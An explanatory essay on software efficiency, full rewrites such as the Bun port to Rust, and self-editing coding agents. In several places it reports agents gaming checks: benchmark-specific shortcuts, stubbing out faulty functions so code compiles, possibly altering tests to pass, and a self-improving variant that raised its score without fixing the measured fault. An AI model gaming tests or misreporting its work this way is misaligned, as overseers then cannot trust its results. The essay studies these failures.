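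These gains are easy to miss or reverse. The C program consists of three nested loops, and their order does not affect the answer. In the lecture, the program took 178 seconds with the best order and 3,057 seconds with the worst. Better compiler settings reduced the best time to 55 seconds. Sharing the outermost loop among the cores then reduced it to 3.2 seconds, but sharing the innermost loop instead raised it to 532 seconds. Sharing the middle loop could have produced wrong answers, because several cores would have updated the same running total at once.

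Few real programs waste as much as the Python version. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says Python is completely unsuited to matrix multiplication and warns that the problem gives exaggerated results. Python programmers who need to multiply large matrices normally call a library that specialists have tuned.

### What a faster part is worth

Most programs also do many different things, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as slow as before. If a part takes up a share f of the running time and becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes

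1 / (1 − f + f / k)

times as fast. This is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

Suppose the water company's overnight billing run takes 500 minutes, of which the price calculations take 25 (5%). Making them 60,000 times faster would save almost all of the 25 minutes, but the run would still take 475. It would be only 5.3% faster, and further work on the price calculations could add almost nothing. But if the program spends 400 minutes (80%) looking up customers in a badly organized file, eliminating those lookups would cut the run to 100 minutes, making it five times as fast.

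The same arithmetic shows who would benefit from a faster Linux kernel. *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2019) measures the share of time five programs spent in the kernel. The right-hand column is calculated from the formula.

| Program and task | Share of time in the kernel | Gain if the kernel took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, running a small data-processing job | 3% | 3% |
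| Build tools, compiling Linux | 7% | 8% |
| PostgreSQL, a database | 17% | 20% |
| Chromium, showing a video and a news article | 29% | 41% |
| Redis, a fast data store | 41% | 69% |

If every kernel operation took twice as long, Redis would take 41% longer, but the Spark job would take 3% longer and its users might never notice.

The limit set by Amdahl's law could protect some of an AI agent's inefficient parts, including parts that serve its values. If an agent spends 0.1% of its computing time checking its plans against its values, deleting the check saves at most 0.1% of that time. But values usually hold an agent back mainly through the opportunities it gives up. Following a rule against cheating customers takes very little computing time but could mean giving up a great deal of profit, and Amdahl's law doesn't limit that loss.

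### What programmers get for the lost speed

Leiserson's lecture lists a dozen properties that programmers value above speed, including correctness, reliability, clarity and ease of testing. When he asked his students for examples, the first two answers were deadlines and cost. He compares performance to a currency that programmers can often exchange for the other properties. Programmers who use Python, for instance, give up speed for programs that are short, quick to write and easy to change.

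For decades, faster processors sped up programs without any work from programmers. In 1977 an Apple II cost $1,395 and its processor ran at 1 MHz, or a million cycles a second. In 2004 Apple sold a computer for $1,499 that ran at 1.8 GHz, 1,800 times as fast. On average, clock speed doubled every two and a half years. Instead of spending a year doubling a program's speed, a programmer could wait for the next computer and spend the year on new features, which are usually easier to sell.

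Clock speeds stopped rising in about 2004. Manufacturers have since added more cores, which don't speed up a program written to do one thing at a time. Adding hardware can still be easier than optimizing the software, as it was for the US tax authority when its new Java engine ran too slowly.

In a 1995 essay, Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who created the Pascal language, complained that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, a claim now called Wirth's law. He recalled that 25 years earlier a text editor had needed about 8,000 bytes of memory and a compiler 32,000, while their successors needed millions, according to *How to restart Moore's law programmatically*. He blamed this mainly on programmers having too little time.

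Reusing code makes the problem worse. MIT CSAIL's article *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a programmer who needs a system to recognize a spoken yes or no. She can save a lot of work by adapting a program that recognizes thousands of words. If the adapted version is 80% as efficient as a purpose-built one, little is lost. But if programmers build twenty such layers, the software is only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, as efficient as it could be.

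This slowdown is hard to reverse. Replacing one of the twenty layers makes the program 25% faster, and replacing ten makes it about nine times faster. But each replacement takes its own work and carries its own risk of breaking something, so a team that judges the layers one at a time may reasonably keep them all.

Tuned code also takes more work to maintain, so tuning can add to a program's technical debt. The lecture's program ran fastest, in 1.7 seconds, when it worked in blocks of 32 by 32. Blocks of 16 took 2.5 seconds and blocks of 64 took 2.3. Leiserson found the best size by experiment. A processor with a different cache may need a different size, so someone has to repeat the experiment when the company changes machines. The final version in the table also uses instructions that some processors do not have.

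### Seven years of Linux on one machine

Ren and colleagues ran 36 releases of the Linux kernel, covering seven years, on the same server to separate the effects of software changes from those of newer hardware. They timed 13 basic operations, such as reading a file or sending a message between programs, with data of several sizes.

Three-quarters of the operations had become slower over the seven years, most of them by at least 50% and some by 100%. These losses are large, but hardware would have become about seven times faster in the same period if it had kept improving at its pre-2004 rate. The kernel therefore slowed down less quickly than Wirth's law would suggest for that era. But because clock speeds were flat, users were more likely to notice the slowdown.

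Ren and colleagues traced most of the slowdown to 11 changes. Four were security measures, four were new features and three were configuration changes. Disabling all 11 made Redis up to 56% faster, and the web servers Apache and Nginx up to 33% and 34% faster. Some of the slowdown served a purpose, since turning off the security measures exposes the machine to attacks.

Some of the slowness was unnecessary, however. One security measure blocks an attack called Spectre, which exploits the way processors start on instructions before it is certain that a program needs them. The measure caused a 68% slowdown in `select`, an operation that checks whether any of a set of connections is ready. Ren and colleagues found that 95% of the affected jumps in `select` came from three places in the code. They rewrote such places to check for the most common cases directly, which reduced the slowdown to 5.7%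 without weakening the protection.

In another case, someone switched on a time-accounting setting by mistake. It slowed all the tests by an average of 50% and stayed on for five versions, a period of more than 11 months. A feature that tracks the memory used by groups of programs went unoptimized for 6.5 years.

Fear of breaking something does not explain these cases very well, because simple speed tests would have revealed both. A slowdown is a regression that leaves every answer correct, so a test that only compares answers will pass. Checking against the water company's file of past readings and bills would catch a wrong bill, but not a billing run that had slowed from two hours to eight.

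### Where small savings add up

Users can avoid many of these slowdowns, but doing so takes work. They can switch off eight of the 11 changes in the kernel's configuration. Red Hat and Suse, which sell versions of Linux to businesses, normally took 6 to 18 months to tune a new kernel before releasing it, according to the study, as quoted by Colyer (2019). Google had more than 100 engineers tuning the kernel for its data centres, and each new version could take them just as long, according to the same study, as cited by Unangst (2019). If they all worked on it full time, that would be 50 to 150 years of labour per version.

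Google can justify this because it has so many computers. Suppose a change saves s dollars a year on each of n servers. It takes W dollars of work, however many servers there are. It has a probability p of failing, and a failure costs l dollars per server. Using the rule for a single change and dividing everything by n, the change is worth making in its first year if

s > W / n + p × l.

A change might save $20 a year per server, cost $50,000 to develop and have a 1% chance of causing a failure that costs $500 per server. The expected cost of failure is $5 per server, so the change pays for itself within a year if the company has more than about 3,300 servers. A company with ten servers would spend $50,000 to save $200 a year, while one with 100,000 would save $2 million a year for an expected cost of $550,000.

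A large company spreads the work of making a change over more machines, but the risk per machine stays the same. If the chance of failure were 5%, the expected loss would be $25 per server, which is more than the saving, so the change would be a mistake for a company of any size. Large companies can reduce the loss by trying a change on a few servers first, if they can recognize a failure when it happens.

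An AI agent that runs as a million copies would be in a position like Google's. Inefficiencies too small to matter in a single copy would be worth removing, and a mistake in removing them would affect every copy at once.

### AI agents as performance engineers

Agents may soon do much of this work on ordinary software as well, and researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how well they do it. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks taken from the histories of ten code bases. Each task gives an agent the code as it was before a commit in which an expert made it substantially faster, a test that measures its speed, and three hours to improve it. To succeed, the agent's version must pass all the correctness checks and run at least 95% as fast as the expert's.

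Shetty and colleagues averaged the agents' speed-ups with the harmonic mean because the geometric mean would have overstated the agents' performance. If code becomes ten times slower on one test and 1,000 times faster on another, the geometric mean is a speed-up of 10. But if each test originally took one second, the two together now take ten seconds instead of two. The harmonic mean is 0.2, which correctly shows a slowdown.

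In May 2025, the best of the six models tested, Claude 4.0, succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks at the first attempt. GPT-4o succeeded on none. Claude 4.0's code was still correct on 70% of the tasks, so it usually failed because its speed-up fell short of the expert's. OpenAI's o4-mini kept the code correct on only 45%. These correctness rates may overstate how reliable the agents are, because a patch that makes no useful change also counts as correct. Among patches that did speed something up, the share that broke something could be higher.

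The agents often misjudged which part of the program was slow, and they avoided or mishandled the lower-level languages typically used for the most speed-critical code. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of the rest. Telling it how the expert had done it raised its first-attempt success rate only slightly, to 5.7%. Some agents changed compiler settings or added shortcuts that worked only for particular inputs.

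These models are several generations old, and current ones probably do much better, though the 2026 benchmarks still found weaknesses. *FormulaCode* (2026), built from 957 real performance problems in scientific Python software, reports that agents can generally make programs faster but do less well than experts. It also reports that they are worse at handling changes that speed up one task and slow down another.

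*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) gives agents working code that is deliberately slow, then checks their results with hidden tests and examines how they got them. Some of the largest speed-ups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark. If the water company timed an agent on the March billing run, for example, the agent could store the March bills and have the program print them instead of calculating them. The run would be extremely fast, but the program would be useless for the April bills. The software around a model also affected results considerably, and a small pilot suggested that a new session, given a summary of the previous one, can find further gains. A low score may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the model.

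Comparisons between agents and experts are not entirely fair to either side. GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite, another set of 100 tasks described in *PerfAgent* (2026), measure agents against optimizations that a human has already found. The experts have a perfect record because their failed searches for speed-ups aren't counted, but the agents know from the start that a speed-up exists and have a test that guides them towards it.

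### When the work is cheap and the risk remains

Cheap AI labour and a very large number of servers both make W / n small, so the condition is close to s > p × l. With cheap AI labour, a small company could afford improvements that today only a company like Google would consider, but it would have to accept the risk that came with them.

Suppose a faster billing run would save the water company 30 days of staff time over the coming years, and a failure would still take up 2,000 days.

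| Who does the work | Work in days | Chance of failure | Expected cost in days | Decision (saving: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer | 40 | 1% | 60 | Leave it |
| An agent, with no human check | 2 | 1% | 22 | Go ahead |
| An agent, with 15 days of human checking | 17 | 1% | 37 | Leave it |
| An agent, with no human check | 2 | 5% | 102 | Leave it |

Fifteen days of checking would be well worth it if it cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%, but the total cost would still exceed the saving. Cheap labour makes the change worthwhile only if checking is also cheap or the agent is reliable enough not to need it.

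Speeding up code is easier to check than most other changes. A programmer adding a feature may have to argue about what the program should do, but a faster program should produce the same output as the slow one. An agent can run both versions on thousands of inputs overnight and compare the results. This should work best for self-contained calculations with an exact specification, such as matrix multiplication, which Lehman would have called S-type programs. Cheap labour will probably remove inefficiency from these programs first.

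Larger systems have more ways to depend on the old version. *SWE-Opt* (2026) instructs agents to reduce both running time and memory use while preserving the program's exact observable behaviour, which can be difficult to define. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Many speed-ups change the order of additions. The difference is harmless on a water bill unless another program compares two totals and rejects the bill if they are not identical.

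Tuned code would also be less of a burden to maintain if agents did the maintenance. They could retune it for each new processor, or generate a fast version from a simple one whenever they needed it. The simple version would then be worth keeping even though it was too slow to use, because it would be easier to read and change, and agents could test each new fast version against it.

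## Rewriting a whole system, from Netscape to Bun

Optimizing a program part by part leaves most of it unchanged. Programmers who think the whole program is a mess would often rather rewrite it from scratch. The programmer Joel Spolsky made the best-known case against doing so in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), an essay about the browser company Netscape.

### The case against starting again

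After version 4.0 of its browser, Netscape decided to rewrite the code from scratch. It never released a version 5. When Spolsky wrote, almost three years after 4.0, the company was only just putting out the first public beta of 6.0, and its market share had plummeted.

Spolsky mainly argues that old code contains knowledge nobody has written down elsewhere. He describes a two-page function that only has to display a window but has collected many odd-looking lines. One handles computers that are short of memory, and another handles a user who pulls out a floppy disk while the program is reading it. Each of these bugs took weeks of real use to find, although the fix may be only a couple of characters long. A team that starts again throws all the fixes away, like the newcomer who deletes the water company's instruction to add 100,000. Spolsky also thinks programmers exaggerate how bad old code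 is, because reading code is harder than writing it.

He also argues that until the new version is ready, the company has only the old one to sell, while its competitors keep improving theirs. Microsoft once abandoned a rewrite of Word from scratch, but it had kept developing the old version throughout, so it lost money without losing its market.

Developing both versions at once has a drawback too, because the new program has to match an old one that keeps changing. Suppose the water company's program has 100 functions and a rewriting team can build 25 a year. If the company freezes the old program, the rewrite takes four years. If other programmers add five new functions a year to the old program, the rewrite takes 100 / (25 − 5), or five years. At 15 new functions a year it takes ten years, and at 25 the team never catches up.

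Later events support Spolsky's claim about the delay more clearly than his claim that the rewrite was a mistake. In *Things We Still Do, Twenty Years Onward*, Sprengers (2022) thinks Netscape probably lost its advantage over Microsoft's Internet Explorer because of the delay, though he also thinks that starting again is sometimes right. The new code eventually led to a successful browser, Firefox, from the open-source project Mozilla. A commenter on the forum Hacker News describes Firefox as a streamlined version of the rewritten Netscape, and counts seven years from Netscape 4.0 to Firefox 1.0. Nobody can tell how Netscape would have done with its old code, since Microsoft was giving Internet Explorer away with Windows.

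### Replacing a system piece by piece

Spolsky recommends keeping the old program and repairing it in stages instead. Programmers can move badly arranged code one piece at a time, and rewrite only the small part that makes the program slow. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, calls this mostly good advice and says that Linux kernel developers tend to rewrite code by evolving the old version into the new one.

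Gradual replacement can also get rid of an old program entirely. Contributors to a *Hacker News* thread on Spolsky's essay (2013) call this the strangler pattern. The water company could put a small program in front of its billing system to send each customer's reading to either the old code or the new. The company would start with a few hundred customers on the new code, compare their bills with the ones the old program produces, and move them back if anything was wrong. Once every customer had moved, it could delete the old program.

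Suppose switching all customers at once has an 18% chance of a failure that loses the company 2,000 days, for an average loss of 360 days. The company could instead move its customers in twenty equal groups. Each move has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure loses 100 days because it affects a twentieth of the customers. The chance that at least one move fails is still about 18%, but the average loss across all twenty is only 20 days. Even if the connecting program takes 100 days to build and run, the average total for the gradual route is 120 days, a third of the average loss from the single switch.

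The main drawback is the connecting code, which programmers have to write, maintain and remember to remove. A project that stops halfway leaves the company with two billing systems. The tax authority's translation of its master file, which had to match the old output while the old system kept running, shows how long such a project can take.

### Eleven days from Zig to Rust

For decades a full rewrite took years of work, which made Spolsky's second argument so strong. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a program of 535,496 lines not counting comments, in 11 days. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and TypeScript, two languages widely used for websites. Sumner began it in 2021 in a language called Zig, and he describes moving it to another language, Rust, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its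 model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

He wanted to change languages because of memory errors. A program has to release each piece of memory exactly once, after it has finished using it. If it never releases the memory, its memory use keeps growing, and if it releases the memory twice or uses it after releasing it, it may crash. Zig programmers write the clean-up instruction themselves wherever one is needed. Rust adds the clean-up automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would misuse memory, except in blocks marked "unsafe".

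Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand, with no time for fixes or new features, and says they would never have done it. At first he did not expect the agents to succeed, and in early May he wrote on Hacker News that there was a very high chance all the new code would be thrown out.

He decided against gradual replacement because of the temporary code it needs. He also decided against redesigning anything he didn't have to. The Rust version was to look like a line-by-line translation, so that the team would still recognize its own program. The work ran as about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in roughly this order:

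1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of stored data stays in use, which a Rust program has to make explicit, and listed the answers in a table.
3. The agents translated three files as a trial.
4. They translated all 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the new code worked yet.
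5. They used the compiler's list of about 16,000 errors as a list of jobs.
6. They got Bun's commands to start, then fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Up to 64 agents worked at once across four copies of the code. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the change, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change without the author's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found that the new code passed some memory to a library that would release it a moment later. Rust's automatic clean-up released the same memory immediately, so the library would have used it after its release and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it contained the kind of error that the port was supposed to prevent.

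Sumner himself mostly watched for recurring mistakes and changed the instructions that produced them. Some agents used version-control commands that disrupted other agents' unfinished work, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, agents swapped faulty functions for empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

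At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the old program. Sumner thinks it replaced three engineer-years of work, which comes to $55,000 per engineer-year. The total excludes his own time and all work after he merged the new code on 14 May. The port had taken 11 days. The stable release came 14 weeks after the merge, on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). The team also added features and fixed many older bugs in those weeks, so only part of that time went into checking the translation.

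### Could the tests catch the mistakes?

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. If the tests had been in Zig, agents would have had to translate them too, and a misunderstanding could have produced the same mistake in both the program and its test.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed new code. He blames Bun's bugs on a team that rushed out features and spent too little time finding faults.

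The two positions can be reconciled. Bugs that survive for years in a well-tested program are, almost by definition, bugs that its tests cannot detect. Mistakes in a new translation can be anywhere, including in the ordinary functions that the tests cover best. The same tests that caught none of the old bugs users were complaining about could therefore catch most of the new mistakes. If the agents made 1,000 mistakes and the tests caught 98% of them, 20 would remain. But Kelley is right that those 20 would be hard to find, because they would be in the places where the tests are weak.

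The agents and Sumner could also compare each new file with the old one. He says he read much of the code side by side, though nobody could have read all of it closely in 11 days. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) cites this procedure in defence of the port, and its author says he favoured the move to Rust from the start. Sumner says the team constantly ran automated tests with random inputs on the Zig version, but Kelley says the team had told him it did no such testing.

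Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch article from May, say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, and some changes may have been legitimate. One test gave Bun a file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version failed this test because of an improvement: it used less memory per level and could read the file. Deciding whether to change the code or the test takes judgement, and an agent whose only goal is to pass the tests has a reason to pick whichever is easier.

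### The regressions

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, all since fixed. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the old program, a very low rate. However, the count predates the stable release and includes only regressions people had noticed.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks almost the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line added a file to a list and also checked that the list was correct. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, because programmers use this kind of check only during development. Bun's automatic page refresh therefore worked for the developers but failed for some users.

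Another regression combined an old mistake with a new one. An agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the Zig program used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some projects reached the new limit and triggered a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, in which the program went one place past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have written into whatever memory came next. The Rust version stopped with an error message, which is much easier to diagnose.

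Rust offers less protection against memory errors inside unsafe blocks, which made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code in July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number of these blocks as a sign that the port did not deliver the memory safety it was meant to provide. Most of the blocks are single lines, often where Bun calls a library in another language, so they narrow down where a programmer has to look for such errors. Piirainen, a long-time user of Bun, also complains that Sumner repeatedly announced release dates and missed them, and that more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. The backlog suggests that deciding what to do with new code remained slow even though writing it had become easy.

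Tests by others give some support to Sumner's claims about stability. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated an operation that had been leaking memory. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed at or below 118 megabytes for all 4,096. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

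Later versions also introduced regressions. Bun 1.4.2 fixed two, one of which first appeared in version 1.4.1, months after the port.

### Why a faithful port stays slow

Translation alone did not make Bun much faster. Sumner measured gains of 2% to 5% on web servers and build tools, and credited them to Rust's ability to optimize across language boundaries. Kelley replied that Zig could do this too and that the Bun team had never switched it on.

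The larger improvements in version 1.4 came from changing how the program works. Typical processor use by Claude Code fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, which the Bun team attributes to changes in how Bun manages memory and how often it looks for memory to reclaim. Until September, the time Bun took to print an object grew with the square of the number of items in it, so twice as many items took four times as long. Jarred Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) reports that with a new method, doubling the items only doubles the time, and an object with 16,000 items prints in 3.2 milliseconds instead of 140. Sumner doesn't say whether the slow method dated from the Zig version, but if it did, a faithful translation would have kept it.

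In the matrix example, moving the calculation from Python to C made it 47 times faster. Reorganizing it to suit the processor, a change that line-by-line translation would not have made, then made it more than 1,300 times faster again. Zig and Rust are both fast languages, so Bun had little speed to gain from switching between them.

A port has to be faithful partly because people check it by comparing it with the old program. If the team redesigns the program during the port, some differences are intentional, and someone has to separate them from the mistakes. Sumner therefore translated the code first, then improved it with the same tests still in place. This avoids part of Spolsky's objection, since the team keeps the old fixes while it redesigns.

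### Where correct behaviour is written down

The port depended on two incomplete descriptions of what Bun should do, its tests and its old code. The tests showed when a translation had gone wrong, and the old code covered thousands of details that nobody had thought to test.

The agents in SlopCodeBench never saw the tests and usually failed some of them, whereas the Bun agents could retry until every test passed. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the tests affected the results.

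Tests written for one program can serve as a specification for another. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, so its developers run Node's tests on every change. Version 1.4 passed 403 of the 415 test files for Node's web server functions but only 22 of the 110 for its debugging tools, so the team can see where the two programs still differ. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a tool that checks TypeScript programs for certain errors. The tool is a port of an existing checker. It passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests and runs at least three times as fast as the original. A gain that large probably took some redesign as well as translation, and thorough tests make redesign much safer.

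Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), concluded from the port that Bun could now be ported to almost any language within a week or two. That may be true of Bun, but many old systems lack comparable tests. The tax authority made up for missing tests by comparing the new engine's output with the old one's, and the water company could do the same with its bills.

Somebody must first decide what is correct when a program is meant to do something no existing program does. Agents may write a new tariff as easily as they translate an old one, but only the translation can be checked against the old program's output. Agents are therefore likely to rewrite well-tested programs first, along with those whose behaviour is worth copying, and to have less effect on systems whose owners want something different.

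A faithful port and a redesign also treat poorly understood code in opposite ways. An agent that translates the water company's program line by line will copy the useless second sort of the customer list, and will copy the instruction to add 100,000 without knowing what it is for. An agent that writes a new program to pass a set of tests will probably leave out the second sort, because no test requires it. It will also leave out the instruction to add 100,000, unless the tests include a meter that has passed zero.

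The same would apply to an AI agent that rebuilt its own program. If it translated its code faithfully, its values would carry over along with its inefficiencies, whether or not it understood either. If it instead designed a replacement from scratch and tested it only on how well it competed, the replacement would keep a rule against cheating customers only if the rule helped it compete or somebody added a test for it.

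## AI agents that edit their own code

Several research groups have built agents that change their own programs, and their results show how often such changes break something. These agents edit only the scaffold around a language model, not the model's weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes self-editing from ordinary programming: an agent that rewrites its own editing tool will handle later tasks differently, whereas repairing somebody else's program leaves the agent unchanged.

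The idea of a program that edits its own code is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Nobody can prove this in practice for a program built around a language model, because even adding a tool that looks useful may make the model perform worse. Newer systems rely on tests instead, so they can miss problems the tests don't cover.

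### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting files, which could only handle a whole file at a time. The system then made 80 new agents, each in the same way:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
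2. A separate model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest children get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

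The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and deciding which children to keep. Those rules favour agents that score well and have few working children. Under the published formula, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has children yet. The two are about equally likely once the better agent has ten working children and the other still has none.

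The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best descendant 50.0%. The successful changes included a tool that could edit part of a file and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Only 51.3% of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so about 39 had lost an ability they needed to continue. Some of the working agents were also worse than their parents. This happened twice in the line that led to the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, and later changes more than made up for the loss both times.

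These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because many of the problems it audited had faulty tests and some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in models' training data. The rise from 20% to 50% is more informative than either score alone, because the same model, with the same training data, powered the agents throughout. The best agent also outperformed the starting agent, by 28.9% to 14.2%, on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages that played no part in its selection.

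A separate run that used Polyglot to select agents shows how selection can exaggerate progress. The score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. When a search picks the best of many agents by a noisy score, the winner's score is usually due partly to luck.

An improvement can also contain a fault that the benchmark does not reveal. The starting agent sometimes returned an empty answer or changed only a project's tests. One change in the winning line added a check that rejects such answers and allows up to three attempts. As first written, the check identifies a test file by the beginning of its full path or by one particular ending, so it would treat a file called `test_table.py` in a deeper folder as part of the program. The first 60 benchmark tasks came from Django and Sphinx, which keep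 their tests in a top-level folder that the check recognizes, so the fault probably lowered the score only slightly.

In another experiment with the system, a variant raised its score without fixing the fault that the score was meant to measure.

### Why the archive helped

Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system. The Polyglot figures below are for the 50-task subset.

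| How the system chose what to change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| No changes (the starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent in the archive, with better ones favoured | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any agent in the archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

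Without an archive, each working child agent replaced its parent, even if it performed worse. One bad change then made the next improvement harder, and only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code. Always choosing the highest scorer worked better, but it ignored weaker agents whose descendants might have overtaken the leader.

Scott Alexander's argument about slack, that moderate competition works better than none or total competition, predicts this order. With no archive, a working agent isn't penalized for a low score. If the highest scorer always becomes the parent, competition is total. The full system lies between the two and did best on both benchmarks. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not just luck, though the restricted versions may vary more from run to run.

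The archive also allows rollback, since the system can return to any earlier working agent. Many software teams keep old versions, but they rarely develop several at once to see which can be improved most.

### SICA

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system called SICA, in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

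Eight of the 15 new versions scored lower on those questions than the version before, six scored higher and one scored the same. With only 50 questions, many of the small falls could be due to chance. Version 13's fall from 44% to 27% is less likely to be chance, but version 14 then scored 53%, the best of the run. A bad version did little lasting harm because the system could still build on a better one.

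SICA also tests whether an agent will remove its own inefficiencies when it is rewarded for doing so. Its overall grade gives half the weight to solving tasks, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed. Under that formula, halving both the starting agent's cost and its running time would have raised the grade as much as adding about 16 points to its average score. Over the run, the agent became much better at its work, but its average cost per problem fell by only 11%, from $1.91 to $1.70, and its average time by only 12%. Solving harder problems may take more computing, or 15 rounds may have been too few to find the savings.

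Competition among agents removes waste only if selection penalizes it. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected its agents only by how many tasks they solved, so it did not penalize waste. Its better agents tended to cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones.

Robeyns and colleagues also found that changes to the scaffold helped little on mathematics and science questions, where the model o3-mini already did well alone. They suspect that steps added to make the system reason more carefully interrupted the reasoning that o3-mini had learned in training. Such steps could quickly become legacy code, since each may compensate for a weakness that the next model doesn't have.

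### Good agents with poor descendants

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are both based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on completed runs. For each agent, it compared the measure the system used to choose parents with the best score that any of the agent's descendants later reached.

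On 60 SWE-bench tasks, an agent's score correlated weakly with how good its best descendants were, at 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores accounted for about 8% and 20% of the variation in how good the best descendants were.

Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They divide the total number of tests passed by agents in the clade by the total number taken. Suppose two agents have two children each, and every agent takes 60 tests. Each clade's total passes would then be divided by 180.

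| | Passed by the agent itself | Passed by its two children | Passed by the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 66 of 120 (55%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

Agent A is the better programmer, but agent B is more likely to become a parent again because its descendants have a better record. To choose a parent, the system makes a random draw for each agent from a range around its clade's record. The range is wider when the clade has taken fewer tests, so an agent with little evidence against it still gets some chances.

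The clade measure correlated at 0.778 with the best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues calculated the measure without the branch containing the best descendant, to avoid circular reasoning. However, agents with more test results count more toward that correlation. When every agent counts equally, the clade measure's correlation falls to 0.512 while SICA's stays at 0.444, so the clade measure's advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot, the clade measure was clearly better with or without the weighting.

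The Huxley-Gödel Machine found slightly better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. All three systems started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, so the top two were only two tasks apart. They differed more in processor time. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 hours, while the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517, partly because it can stop testing an unpromising agent after a few tasks. SICA stopped early, when its requests repeatedly became too long for the model to read.

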